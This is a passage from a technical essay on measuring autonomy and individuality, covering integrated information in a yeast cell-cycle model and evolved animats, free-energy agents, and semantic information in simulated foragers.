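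From the right starting state, the model passes through a sequence of nine states that matches the phases of cell division. The last is a fixed point, where the model stays until an outside signal restarts the cycle. Of the 512 possible states, 378 lead to this fixed point.

The study predates φₛ and used Φ, a measure from 2014. Φ measures how much the least damaging cut changes the list of everything that each group of elements does within the candidate set. Its values are distances between probability distributions rather than bits, and Marshall and colleagues calculated them with an approximation. Otherwise, Φ and φₛ define borders similarly.

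One of the nine proteins, SK, starts the cycle by sending signals to the others but receives none back, so it cannot belong to any integrated set. Marshall and colleagues tested every possible set of the other eight at the fixed point. Only five had a Φ above zero, and three of those were local maxima, meaning roughly that adding or removing elements lowered the score:

| Set | Φ |
|---|---|
| All eight proteins except SK | 0.431 |
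| Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1 | 0.090 |
| Cdc2/13, Ste9, Rum1, Cdc2/13*, Wee1 and Cdc25 | 0.001 |

(Cdc2/13* and Cdc2/13 are separate elements of the model.) The main border therefore encloses everything except SK. Marshall and colleagues treat the two smaller sets as causally relevant subsystems. Strict exclusion would discard both because they lie inside a higher-scoring set, so the most biologically interesting result in the table depends on relaxing that rule.

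Earlier researchers had studied the model by "pinning" proteins, or holding them at their fixed-point values, to see whether more starting states then lead to the normal end of the cycle. When Marshall and colleagues pinned the proteins one at a time, only pinning Cdc2/13, Ste9 or Rum1 increased the number of such states. Pinning SK made no difference, and pinning any of the other five reduced it. The causal analysis had identified the same three proteins as a unit without using this information.

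The analysis also suggested how the network controls itself. Pinning four proteins together (Ste9, Rum1, Wee1 and Cdc25) sends all 512 states to the normal end point, so someone outside the network can control it through them. Within the network, the four as a group have no joint effect that their parts lack, and are instead the targets of control. Of 49 groups or single proteins with irreducible effects, 42 constrain the next state of at least one of the four, whereas 30 constrain at least one of the other proteins. The trio of Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1 makes the four most likely to take the values they have at the normal end point. Marshall and colleagues predict from this that disabling all three genes in real yeast would have a greater effect than the sum of the effects of disabling each one.

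The paper's best evidence that causal analysis adds something to dynamics comes from the backbone, a reduced version of the network with only the connections needed to reproduce the normal sequence of states. Both networks go through that sequence identically. The full network was a local maximum of Φ in all eight states where the calculation was possible. (The ninth can only arise through SK, so it has no cause inside the set.) The backbone as a whole had a Φ of zero. Its largest integrated part contained six proteins, was a local maximum in only three of the eight states, and had no irreducible effects from groups of proteins.

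Marshall and colleagues conclude that the full network has borders that it maintains itself, while the backbone performs the same function without them. An early chemical system could then plausibly have functioned before it was an individual. But "maintains" is a strong word for what they measured. The border stays the same because the same set of eight proteins scores highest as the cycle proceeds. Nothing in the model repairs a border, and no protein can leave or join.

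Much of the result is also visible in the wiring diagram. SK is outside because nothing feeds back to it, and the eight others are the largest group in which every element can reach every other. The backbone scores zero because two of its proteins have lost all their outputs. The analysis does show that the eight together outscore every smaller group, and that this depends on the network's state. When only SK is active, for example, the single local maximum contains six proteins. But the biologists who built the model chose which proteins to include, so the method was not tested on separating a cell from its surroundings.

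Marshall and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The model leaves out most of the cell, including its membrane, and they say that a convincing test would use a detailed model of a cell with some of its environment. They also consider that the membrane might fall outside the causal border, as a helpful background condition, which is not what someone who regards the membrane as the cell's Markov blanket would expect.

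Because the score depends on the current state, the border can change at each step. It can therefore reflect some changes of membership, but the theory has no rule for deciding whether a complex at one step is the same individual as a complex at the next.

### Lattices that do very little

*Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2014), showed that very simple systems can have enormous integrated information. Aaronson used an early version of the measure, which divides a system in two, randomises each half in turn and adds up the uncertainty this causes in the other half's next state. His example takes a list of numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial and outputs the polynomial's value at a series of points. Every sizeable group of outputs then depends as much as possible on every sizeable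 group of inputs. CD and DVD players use the same operation to correct errors.

The score was undefined at first because every division of the system tied for the lowest ratio but gave very different losses, and the early measure had no rule for ties. Aaronson solved this by making half the outputs duplicates of the other half. This reduced the mixing, but it gave the system a definite score equal to half of all the information it can hold. With enough numbers, this score exceeds any plausible value for a brain. He adds that codes in which each output depends on only a few inputs have much the same property, so the example does not need an unrealistic number of connections.

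Tononi accepted the conclusion and, according to Aaronson in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, replied that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be enough. The grid's score grows in proportion to its width, or the square root of the number of gates, because that is roughly how many connections must be cut to split it in half. A line of gates scores near zero at any length because cutting one connection divides it. Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, points out that the grid keeps its score even if every gate is at 0 and nothing ever changes.

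Tononi argued that science often overturns common sense, so an odd result does not refute a theory. Aaronson answered that a definition has to get the clear cases right before anyone can trust it on the hard ones, and that nobody would accept a new thermometer that showed boiling water as colder than ice.

How much this matters for borders depends on what they are meant to enclose. A grid can reasonably be called one causal whole, since a disturbance to one gate affects its neighbours and then theirs. A still system can be integrated too, as the yeast network had its score of 0.431 at a fixed point, where nothing changes. But the grid shows that we can't infer agency from integration. It also follows the parity rule from the previous section, under which every pattern leaves copies of itself. Integrated information would put the border around a large part of the board, without picking out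 the copies.

The problem remains under the 2022 definition, although the details of the example change. In a two-by-two grid where each gate takes the XOR of its neighbours, opposite corners have the same neighbours and always receive the same value. Different states therefore lead to the same result, so the present state does not determine which state caused it. In a 100-by-100 grid, every state that can arise has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely predecessors. The formula multiplies the loss for causes by the probability of the chosen predecessor, so the grid's φₛ is practically zero. But if we treat one outer row as fixed background, every state of the remaining 99-by-100 rectangle has exactly one predecessor, and φₛ is of the order of 100 bits. The grid still contains a very large complex, whose border must exclude some of the gates even though they all follow the same rule.

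### Large systems and their environments

Organisms have far more than eight elements, so it matters how the score behaves as systems grow. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, answer this for a model with infinitely many elements. Each element is +1 or −1 and tends to follow the average of all of them, written m, with a strength J. The average then changes according to

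m' = tanh(Jm).

The critical point is J = 1. At or below it, the elements cancel out and m settles at zero. Above it, they align more as J increases, and m settles at a positive or negative value.

The least damaging cut isolates one element out of N, which weakens J by a fraction 1/N. Each of the others changes only slightly as a result, but there are N of them, so the total effect stays finite as N grows:

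φ = ½ J |dm/dJ|.

The score for the whole infinite system is therefore its sensitivity to a small weakening of its connections. It is about 0.28 when J is 1.5, 4.3 when J is 1.01 and 43 when J is 1.0001, and it grows without limit as J approaches 1 from above. At any other value of J, the score per element falls to zero as the system grows. Aguilera and Di Paolo suggest that living things may have to stay near critical points to remain integrated as they grow, but they present this as speculation based on a highly idealised model.

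They also changed the measure so that it counts only effects, follows them over many steps instead of one, and lets elements outside the group under study behave normally. They made this last change because the standard method treats some of those elements as noise, which moved the critical point in large systems.

The 2022 definition has a different problem with size. In a one-way ring where each element copies the previous one with a one-in-ten chance of error, the chance that all n elements copy correctly is 0.9ⁿ, and this factor multiplies the whole score. For a ring of 100 elements, φₛ is less than 0.0001. The ring would still be a complex, because every smaller piece of it is a one-way chain and scores zero. But if each element also had a slight tendency to keep its own value, single elements could easily outscore the ring, and the definition would yield 100 individuals instead of one.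 A defender can reply that the full theory also requires a search over coarser units, which can be more reliable than their elements. Including these units makes the search considerably larger.

Aguilera and Di Paolo then test the border between an "agent" and its "environment." The agent is a large group of elements that influence one another with strength r. The environment is another large group whose elements influence only the agent. Agent and environment affect each other with strength c. Near the critical point, where r + c² = 2, the agent's score is proportional to r, and the score of agent and environment together is proportional to c² with the same multiplier. The agent alone therefore scores higher there if c is less than 1, and the combined system scores higher if c is greater than 1.

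The border encloses the agent when c = 0.8 and both the agent and its environment when c = 1.2. In a second model, the agent has separate sensory and motor regions and the environment has its own dynamics. The same switch occurs there, but the agent keeps its separate border over a slightly wider range of c.

This is a reasonable way to say when two things have become one, and it would apply to a lichen as well as to an animal. It fits agents less well, because stronger interaction with the environment can be enough to remove the border in this model, yet a climber who interacts more intensely with a rock face is not obviously less of an individual. The result also depends on letting the environment's state change. The standard rule holds that state fixed, so influences that leave the agent and return through the environment would not count towards the agent's score.

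### The cost of an exact answer

An exact calculation needs the probability of every next state from every present state, under intervention. The yeast model has 512 starting states, which are easy to generate from a known rule, but 50 binary elements have about 10¹⁵. The calculation must also compare 2ⁿ − 1 candidate sets for n elements and consider the possible cuts of each set. Under the 2022 definition, there are 681,867 ways to divide eight elements into parts and assign directions to the cuts, although some of these sever the same connections. For 20 elements, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and a computer checking a billion a second would need more than 40 years for that one candidate set.

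Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) accept in *Upper bounds for integrated information* that the theory's full causal structure cannot feasibly be calculated exactly for realistic systems. They are working on upper bounds, which could allow estimates from simple properties such as the pattern of connections. But a bound on a score does not locate a border, because the border depends on which of many overlapping sets scores highest.

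Others have replaced the measure with ones that are easier to compute. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six of these, which use a system's observed behaviour and need no interventions. No two agreed consistently across all the tests. In one test, two connected elements received increasingly similar random noise. A good measure should fall to zero as the elements become copies of each other. Three of the six did, but one didn't change, one grew without limit and one became negative.

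Their comparison of six eight-element networks was more encouraging. Four of the six measures ranked a simple one-way ring first, and all six ranked the fully connected network last. But the rankings were roughly the reverse of those from a standard index of how complex a network's structure is. These results concern substitutes for the theory's measure, as Mediano and colleagues stress, so they are not evidence against φₛ itself. The researchers also scored whole networks chosen in advance and did not search for borders inside them.

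A more serious problem for drawing borders is that many substitutes give one-way systems a positive score. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Tegmark (2016) classifies hundreds of possible measures by how they approximate a divided system and how they compare it with the real one, and tabulates the properties of 15. Only four of the 15 are zero both for systems in which one part only receives influence and for those in which it only sends it. With any of the other 11, a one-way attachment like SK in the yeast network could count towards the integration of the whole.

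## Evolved simulated agents on which the measures were compared

An animat, unlike the yeast network, has behaviour that can be compared with its scores. It is a simulated agent with a few sensors, hidden elements and motors, each either on (1) or off (0), and is small enough for a researcher to know everything about it. At each step the simulated world sets the sensors, the hidden elements and motors update by fixed rules, and the motors move the animat. The animat's genome, a string of numbers, specifies the wiring and the rules. A program tests a population of animats on a task, copies the better ones more often and adds random mutations. After tens of thousands of generations, some animats do the task well. Separate runs often produce different networks, so animats that do equally well can differ internally.

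Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, judged the measures by how closely they correlated with performance. They evolved 64 separate populations of animats in a maze of walls, each with one door. A signal inside each door shows which way to turn for the next one, but it vanishes when the animat leaves the door, so the animat has to store it. Across the runs, final performance had a rank correlation of 0.94 with an early version of integrated information, 0.63 with the information that the sensors give about the next motor state, and 0.34 with self-prediction (A*) for the whole network. The best animat reached 88 per cent of the maximum score. It stored the door signal as one bit in a single element connected to itself, and that bit determined which way it turned at the next wall.

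Given these correlations, integrated information seems to be a good indicator of performance on tasks that need memory. Testing whether a measure captures anything besides performance requires agents that perform equally well.

### Ninety-seven agents on a winding path

Albantakis (2021) compared the measures on evolved simulated agents called animats in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*. Each animat has to follow a winding path and turn left or right where a symbol marks a bend. In the simplest condition, 0 always means left and 1 always means right. In another, the meanings of the two symbols are random in each trial, so the animat has to learn and remember them (associative memory). The last condition is similar but has four possible symbols.

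Albantakis ran 50 evolutions for each condition, took one animat from the final generation of each, and analysed those that completed every path. All 50 animats completed every path in the condition without memory, as did 31 in the condition with two changing symbols and 16 in the condition with four. These 97 animats had at most four hidden elements. Every condition included "recurrent" animats, which had feedback between different hidden elements, and "feedforward" animats, which did not. Even the feedforward animats had at least one element that fed back to itself.

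The measures were of four types. Structural measures describe the wiring. Informational measures rely on observing the animat's activity, and causal measures on intervention. Dynamical measures describe the sequence of states, for example how far it can be compressed. The main results were:

| Measure | Type | Result | Mainly followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group of elements that can all reach one another | structural | both kinds of wiring evolved in every condition | wiring |
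| Conditional autonomy A, given the last four sensor states | informational | about 0 bits without memory, about 1 bit with it | task |
| Self-prediction A* | informational | different in each condition, highest in recurrent animats | task and wiring |
| Information from sensors about the next motor state | informational | lowest with two changing symbols | input-output behaviour |
| Causal version of A | causal | higher with memory, but varied widely within a condition | task and wiring |
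| Integrated information Φ | causal | zero in all feedforward animats | wiring |
| Hidden elements' share of an action's direct causes | causal | varied widely within every condition | individual strategy |
| Compressibility of recorded activity | dynamical | correlation of 0.79 with sensor-motor information | input-output behaviour |

Animats in the same condition had nearly the same A. They are deterministic, so A is the uncertainty that remains about the hidden elements and motors once you know the last four sensor states. In the memory conditions A is about one bit, which probably encodes what the symbols mean in the current trial. An animat that learned the meaning twenty steps ago still has that information, although no recent sensor reading contains it. Albantakis suggests that the bit might disappear if A included enough of the past, as happened with the walker in the corridor. But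 she argues that a measure of autonomy should not discount memory altogether, because an animat that can act on something it learned earlier depends less on its immediate surroundings.

The causal version of A correlated with the observational one at 0.70, but varied a good deal between animats that did the same task. Setting the elements by hand shows how an animat would respond in states that never arise during the task, and two successful animats can respond very differently in those states.

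A* had a correlation of 0.99 with the entropy of the animat's states, so in these deterministic agents it mostly reflects how varied those states are. A and A* correlated at 0.85, but since A barely varied within a condition, most of that correlation probably comes from differences between tasks. Φ had no clear correlation with either informational closure or its non-trivial version. The hidden elements' share of an action's causes did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. For example, in the condition without memory, one animat had a Φ of zero and a low causal A, but its hidden elements contributed a lot to its actions. Another had intermediate Φ and causal A, but its hidden elements contributed little.

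Markov blankets do not distinguish these agents from one another, because all 97 have one in the traditional sense, whatever their wiring. Albantakis notes that an animat's sensors and motors form this blanket, since they stand between its hidden elements and the world. None of the agents has a blanket in the sense that Friston's theory requires, because they do not organise themselves.

### Free energy and integration in the same agents

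In *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024) studied agents to which the free-energy tradition does apply. Each agent learns a model of how its observations arise and uses it to choose actions. Its task is to drive around a track without touching the walls. Its free energy is −log q(o), where q(o) is the probability it gave to the observation that then occurred. Langer and colleagues trained 1,000 agents for each of three model sizes, with two, three or four binary nodes.

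The simplest integration measure compared adds up how much the other nodes' states improve the prediction of each node's next state, once its own state and the agent's action are known. Agents with lower free energy tended to score higher on it, and the rank correlation was strong for agents with four nodes. The correlation was weaker for the measures from integrated information theory, and very weak for the latest versions. However, these scores describe the agent's model of the world, which can be integrated even if the hardware that runs it is not.

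Free energy was a poor predictor of success. Its correlation with the time an agent spent clear of the walls was between 0.01 and −0.11, and a few agents had very low free energy but were stuck almost all the time. Presumably an agent stuck against a wall observes much the same thing at every step, which is easy to predict. When Langer and colleagues let the agents learn every part of the model at once, most kept turning in one direction forever. They therefore supplied the relation between observations and internal states from samples, which made the task easier.

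### Tracing an action back through the agent

An animat's next move may depend on what its sensors register now or on something it stored much earlier. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) distinguished these cases by tracing the causes of each move back through the animat's network.

An AND gate, which turns on only if both its inputs were on, illustrates Juel and colleagues' measure of causal strength. If the gate is on, both inputs must have been on. That had a probability of 1/4 beforehand and is now certain, so the two inputs together are the cause, with a strength of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the gate is off because one input was off, knowing only that the gate is off raises the probability that this input was off from 1/2 to 2/3, so the strength is log₂ (4/3), or about 0.4 bit. Juel and colleagues trace the causes of the motors' state back one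 step at a time until only sensors remain or they have gone back 15 steps.

Their animats live in a world where blocks fall diagonally, one at a time. An animat moves sideways to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Juel and colleagues evolved 50 populations in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Catch | Avoid | Sensors | Populations reaching 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | size 1 | size 3 | 2 | 49 |
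| Hard task | sizes 1 and 4 | sizes 2 and 3 | 2 | 48 |
| One sensor | size 1 | size 3 | 1 | 11 |

The causal chains stayed inside the animat for the shortest time in the baseline condition, longer in the hard task and longest with one sensor. The main analysis of the one-sensor condition used only the 11 successful populations. This order is expected from the memory each condition requires. With one sensor, for example, the animat has to combine several successive readings to tell a small block from a large one.

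In the hard task, the direct causes were spread over more elements than in the baseline, but hidden elements did not make up a larger share of them. The hidden share rose in animats with one sensor, though some of that rise may be automatic, because these animats have one fewer sensor that could be counted among the causes. The method also showed that the same move by the same animat can have different causes at different times, which a single score for the whole animat would not capture.

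A music box would score highly on this test. Each position of its cylinder causes the next, so the causal chain behind every note stays inside the box for as long as the tune has been playing. A long chain shows that an action does not depend on recent input, but the music box has one without responding to its surroundings. Juel and colleagues also leave open whether the cause of an action's cause is itself a cause of the action, and they take the animat's border as given.

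### Two animats with perfect scores

In *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017), both animats catch every block of size 1 and avoid every block of size 3. They come from an earlier experiment, reported in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014), in which 13 of 50 evolutionary lines performed this task perfectly. Seven of the 13 final animats were feedforward, and six had an integrated core.

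Each of the two animats needs only two hidden elements. In one, each element feeds back to itself but not to the other, so the animat's Φ is zero. In the other, the two elements feed back to each other and form a very small complex. Albantakis concludes that the second animat contains something with its own causal border, while the first is only "a cascade of switches", and any border around it is the observer's choice.

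Whether the first animat contains any individuals depends on the version of the theory. In the version used here, a single element could not be a complex because it cannot be divided. Under the 2022 measure from the previous section, an element that feeds back to itself can be a complex, so the animat might contain two single-element individuals instead of none.

Animats with equal scores could also behave differently. The seven feedforward animats showed only two kinds of behaviour, whereas the six with an integrated core all behaved differently from one another. Among the animats with perfect scores in every generation the researchers examined, those with a core produced 332 patterns of behaviour and those without produced 44. The experiment therefore found different ways of passing the same test, but did not show that any feedforward animat behaved like an integrated one throughout.

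On harder tasks, integration was an advantage. When the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, they needed to combine readings from at least three earlier steps. No animat without an integrated core scored above 89.8 per cent. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, attribute such advantages to an integrated network's ability to fit more mechanisms into the same number of elements and connections. This ability matters a great deal when animats are limited to four hidden elements, but the experimenters chose that limit.

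### One animat at two scales

The best animat on that last task, with a score of 97.7 per cent, has three hidden elements that all feed back to one another. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) rebuilt it by hand from 72 simple logic gates. A group of 10 to 17 gates replaces each hidden element and motor, and takes four small steps to do what the original did in one. The rebuilt animat moves exactly as the original does.

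One can describe the same machine as 72 gates or as seven larger elements, including the two sensors. Albantakis and colleagues found that the 43 gates making up the three hidden elements had a Φ of only 0.032. The gates within each group are connected mostly in one direction, so one possible cut affects only two gates. The same part of the machine has a higher Φ when treated as three larger elements, because that cut then changes how the elements constrain one another.

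The scale also determines whether a move has a single cause. To go left, the animat turns one motor on and leaves the other off. At the level of gates, each motor's state has its own cause, but the combination has none, because the gates that set the two motors share no inputs. At the level of larger elements, the combination has its own cause, which involves one sensor and two hidden elements and has a strength of 0.35 bit.

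Under integrated information theory, the right scale is the one with the highest Φ, but searching for it was not feasible even for this animat, whose gates are all known. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller set of gates or an intermediate grouping might have a higher Φ than the three hidden elements. The animat's border is therefore provisional until someone completes the search.

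### Whether identical behaviour means equal autonomy

Albantakis accepts that a feedforward network could in principle do any task, given enough elements and time. In the experiment from which her two animats came, each block fell for 36 steps, so a chain of elements that passed every sensor reading along could hold all the readings from a trial, and further elements could compute the right move from them. Holding the readings from two sensors would take about 70 elements, whereas two hidden elements were enough for the simplest task. This raises the question of whether such an animat would be less autonomous than one with an integrated core if the two behaved identically.

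On the behavioural view, two animats that always behave alike are equally autonomous, even if they are wired differently. The best argument for this view is that the difference in wiring would never affect what the animats did in any trial. Natural selection could not favour one over the other, except by penalising the extra elements. If a measure still assigns them different degrees of autonomy, it is fair to ask what the extra autonomy enables an agent to do. Edlund and colleagues reason similarly about complexity, though not about autonomy, when they use performance as an independent check and doubt any measure that does not rise as an organism adapts.

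According to the structural answer, autonomy is self-determination, which requires a self. A behavioural test presupposes this self, because someone has already decided which parts make up the agent. Two unconnected devices in one case, one working the left motor and the other the right, might together move just as a single agent would. Albantakis points out that informational closure and dynamical complexity can give similar results for several independent modules and for one unified system. To tell these apart, one has to examine which parts affect which others.

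A radio-controlled puppet also shows that behaviour is not enough, because it could move exactly like an animal while its operator made the decisions. This supports the structural side less than it seems to. Unlike the puppet, the feedforward animat turns sensor readings into moves with its own elements, and the causes of a move may lie dozens of steps back inside it. The puppet example shows that it matters where the causes of behaviour are, which Juel and colleagues' method can reveal, but not that those causes have to form a loop.

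The assumption of identical behaviour also holds only for a limited time. A chain of 36 elements loses any information older than 36 steps, whereas a loop can store a bit indefinitely. If their lives had no fixed length, the two animats would eventually behave differently, and a behavioural test would then favour the loop too. But the loop need not be integrated, because the evolved feedforward animats had elements that fed back to themselves, and such elements can store a bit just as long while Φ remains zero.

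The structural answer is convincing about whether an animat is one thing or several, since the two devices in one case would otherwise count as one. It is less convincing about agency, which concerns whether a system's actions depend on information about its surroundings and whether they serve its continuation or goals. The answers to both questions depend on what the system would do in different circumstances, so they must be the same for two animats that would always act the same way. A feedforward animat could therefore be less of an individual than a recurrent one without being less of an agent.

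### What animats leave out

Animats were useful here because their design avoids most of the difficulties that organisms present. The experimenters decided which elements belonged to the animat and which to its world, whereas an animal's body has to be distinguished from its surroundings by some other means. An animat's wiring evolves between generations but does not change during its life. Albantakis says that the 2021 comparison does not address metabolism or self-maintenance.

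When integrated information theory identifies a border, that border differs from the one a biologist would draw. In the block-catching animats, the sensors receive nothing from the rest of the network and the motors send nothing back to it. Albantakis and colleagues therefore count both as technically part of the environment, and only the integrated core as the autonomous entity. In an animal, signals from the muscles and joints return to the brain, so the theory might include more of the body, but this cannot be tested on animats that lack such feedback.

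The animats' small size is another limitation. Edlund and colleagues calculate that the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* can be divided into groups in about 10⁴⁵⁷ ways, so repeating their analysis on even this simple nervous system would require approximations. The correlations between measures may also differ in larger networks or in ones with noisy elements, since all 97 animats in the 2021 comparison were small and deterministic.

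An animat's behavior does not affect how long it exists. Catching a block does not feed it, and failing to avoid one does not harm it. An animat that failed every trial would run for as many steps as one that made no mistakes. The program counts successes at the end and uses the total to set how often it copies the genome, so the goal of catching small blocks is in the scoring rule.

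## A food-seeking agent and the information that keeps it alive

Nothing that an animat senses affects how long it exists. By contrast, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, focus on survival. A system may share a lot of information with its environment, and they call the part that contributes causally to its continued existence semantic information. To identify this part, they destroy some of the shared information and see whether the system survives as well without it.

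### Viability and scrambling

The calculation needs a division of the world into a system S and an environment E, a probability distribution over their starting states S₀ and E₀, and a time τ at which to check on the system. It also needs a viability function V, a number for the degree to which the system still exists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy:

V = −H(S_τ).

Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a high-entropy system is unlikely to be in one of those few arrangements. Suppose 2¹⁰ of a system's 2¹⁰⁰ possible states are viable. If its entropy is 91 bits, the probability that it is viable is at most about 0.1. But low entropy does not guarantee viability, because a system can reliably be in a state that is not viable. If the viable states can be listed, the probability of being in one of them is an alternative viability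 function.

Full scrambling replaces the starting distribution p(s₀,e₀) with p(s₀)p(e₀). Each state of the system and each state of the environment is as common as before, but neither now gives any information about the other. The system and environment then develop by their usual rules, and the loss of viability at time τ,

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled),

is the value of the information.

To find out which information mattered, Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble it partially. A function φ sorts the environment's states into groups, and the system keeps only its information about the group:

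p̂(s₀|e₀) = p(s₀|φ(e₀)).

They try every possible grouping. The amount of stored semantic information is the smallest I(S₀;E₀) that remains under any grouping that leaves viability unchanged.

Observed semantic information is what the system acquires over time. Measuring it involves leaving the starting distribution alone and scrambling the system's responses, so that its next state depends only on its present state and the group to which the environment's state belongs. Transfer entropy, which here is the non-closure nC summed over all the steps, replaces I(S₀;E₀). A bird's memory of where it hid its food is stored semantic information, while what a bacterium learns by sensing a chemical gradient as it swims is observed semantic information.

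### One meal in five possible places

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example is an agent in a row of five locations. It starts in location 3, and one unit of food is equally likely to be in any of the five. The agent's memory contains a target, which at first is the food's location. At each step the agent moves towards its target, and it eats if it comes within one location of the food. The agent dies if it has not eaten by step 5.

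The target and the food share log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information. An agent in location 3 can eat at once if the food is in location 2, 3 or 4, so it doesn't need to distinguish between these. It needs to know only whether the food is in location 1, in the middle three or in location 5, which takes 1.37 bits. These 1.37 bits are the stored semantic information, about 60 per cent of the total.

Working through the rules for several groupings, and ignoring a small chance that the food decays, gives these death rates at step 5:

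| What the target still indicates about the food | Bits kept | Agents that starve |
|---|---|---|
| Exact location | 2.32 | 0% |
| Location 1, the middle three, or location 5 | 1.37 | 0% |
| Locations 1 to 3, or 4 to 5 | 0.97 | 7% |
| The middle three, or one of the two ends | 0.97 | 20% |
| Nothing | 0 | 24% |

The third and fourth rows keep the same number of bits, but almost three times as many agents starve in the fourth. Mutual information alone would not reveal this difference.

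Kolchinsky and Wolpert report that full scrambling reduces viability by 22.1 bits. They assume that the dead state has an internal entropy of 100 bits, because there are many more ways to be dead than alive. Since 24 per cent of the scrambled agents die, we would expect a loss of about 24 bits, so the reported figure mostly reflects that assumption. The 1.37 bits of semantic information do not depend on the assumption.

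They divide the loss by the 2.32 bits of shared information to get a "thermodynamic multiplier" of 9.5. Acquiring a bit of information takes a minimum amount of work, which could instead have lowered the system's entropy by one bit, so a multiplier above 1 means that the information benefits the system more than that minimum work would have. The ratio is enormous for real food, because acquiring a bit at room temperature takes a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, while learning which of two places contains a hamburger takes one bit of information and gains the finder half a million joules on average.

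In a second version, the agent moves away from its target. Scrambling then helps the agent, and the value of its information is −13.7 bits. The amount of semantic information is still 1.37 bits, because the definition counts any information that affects viability, whether it helps or harms the agent. Only the sign of ΔV distinguishes the two cases.

### Why a stone scores zero

Suppose we swap stones between fields and return a year later. About as many will have crumbled as if we had left them alone, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert conclude that a stone's information about its field has very little value. They conclude the same about hurricanes, which depend on a constant flow of energy from warm sea to cold air. A hurricane moved to a different patch of warm sea under cold air will be in much the same condition an hour later. But a food-caching bird moved to a different forest cannot find the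 food it stored and is more likely to die. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue for these three cases without calculating the value of the information.

The stone's score is easy to prove in the ideal case where nothing outside the system affects it. Its later states then depend only on its own starting state:

p(s_τ) = Σ p(s_τ|s₀) p(s₀),

where the sum runs over s₀. Scrambling does not change p(s₀), so it cannot change p(s_τ) or any viability calculated from it. The stored bit, which scores full autonomy on both A* and A, therefore has no semantic information, even if its environment contains an exact copy of it. The copier, the matched copier and the XOR bit also score zero when viability is negative entropy, because each is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 after scrambling.

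Semantic information separates agents from persisting structures more directly than self-prediction does. A stone can score highly on A* just by staying as it is, whereas semantic information measures whether a system's persistence depends on the information it has about its surroundings, which is close to the definition of an agent. A Markov blanket doesn't require this dependence, since a stone can have one at its surface without using any information that crosses it.

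But the stone's score depends on which stones and fields we include. Suppose half of all sites are wet and half are dry, with granite boulders at the wet sites and blocks of rock salt at the dry ones. The material of a block then carries one bit of information about the climate. If we scramble the blocks, a quarter of the sites will be wet and have salt, which will dissolve. The blocks therefore have one bit of stored semantic information, even though they have only stayed where they could last.

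Observed semantic information gives the right answer here. In the actual world each block stays as it is, so knowing the climate doesn't help predict its next state. The transfer entropy is zero, so there is nothing to scramble. The observed version seems the better test for agency, as long as the observation period starts early enough to include the bird hiding its food.

### A forager with a noisy sensor

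*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to a more realistic agent. The agent is a forager that moves across a plane at constant speed and dies when its fuel runs out. Food appears at random places and decays. The forager can detect food within a distance R and collect it within a smaller distance r, a quarter of R in the simulations. When it detects food, it turns towards the food and continues in a straight line until it collects something.

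The viability function is the forager's expected lifetime. Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the information by adding noise to the sensor instead of trying every grouping of the environment's states. At noise level η, the forager's heading is off by a random angle of up to 180η degrees either way, and each detection provides log₂(1/η) bits. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

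Lifetime hardly changed until the noise reached a critical value, and then fell steeply. The reason is geometrical. A forager that heads slightly to one side of its food still passes within r of it, so it can afford an error of up to arcsin(r/R), or about 14.5 degrees here. The corresponding amount of information per detection is

log₂ π − log₂ arcsin(r/R),

with the angle in radians, or about 3.6 bits. Sowinski and colleagues call this the semantic threshold. Information above it has almost no effect on survival, while a forager with less information sometimes misses its food. An extra bit adds most to the forager's lifetime near the threshold. The threshold was the same at different speeds and for three other ways of searching, including a random walk.

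A strict reading of the original definition would instead make the semantic information infinite, because it requires viability to stay exactly the same. An exact direction contains infinitely many bits, and even a small error makes the forager travel slightly further, which shortens its lifetime a little. Applying the definition to continuous quantities therefore requires choosing a tolerance for small losses of viability.

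The value of the information also depends on how much food there is. Sowinski and colleagues calculate that a forager with a useless sensor has an expected lifetime of

(s₀/μ) / (1 − v/v*),

where s₀ is its starting fuel, μ is the rate at which it burns fuel, v is its speed and v* is the speed at which it would run into enough food by chance to live indefinitely. Richer surroundings lower v*. With half a tank of fuel and v at 40 per cent of v*, a blind forager lasts about 0.83 times as long as a full tank would. As v approaches v*, its lifetime grows without limit. The same forager with the same sensor could therefore depend on its information in a poor environment and not need it in a rich one. Semantic information describes an agent in a particular setting, and a low score there does not show that the agent could not use information elsewhere.

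### Applications from 2024 to 2026

In *Exo-Daisy World*, Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024) studied a biosphere rather than an individual. In their model, black and white daisies warm or cool a planet by absorbing or reflecting light from a star of varying brightness. The model's four variables can be divided into agent and environment in 14 ways, and they chose by hand to treat the daisies as the agent. They left out the scrambling because trying every intervention is feasible only for the smallest systems. Their results therefore show how strongly the daisies and planet depend on each other, but not how much of that dependence keeps the daisies alive.

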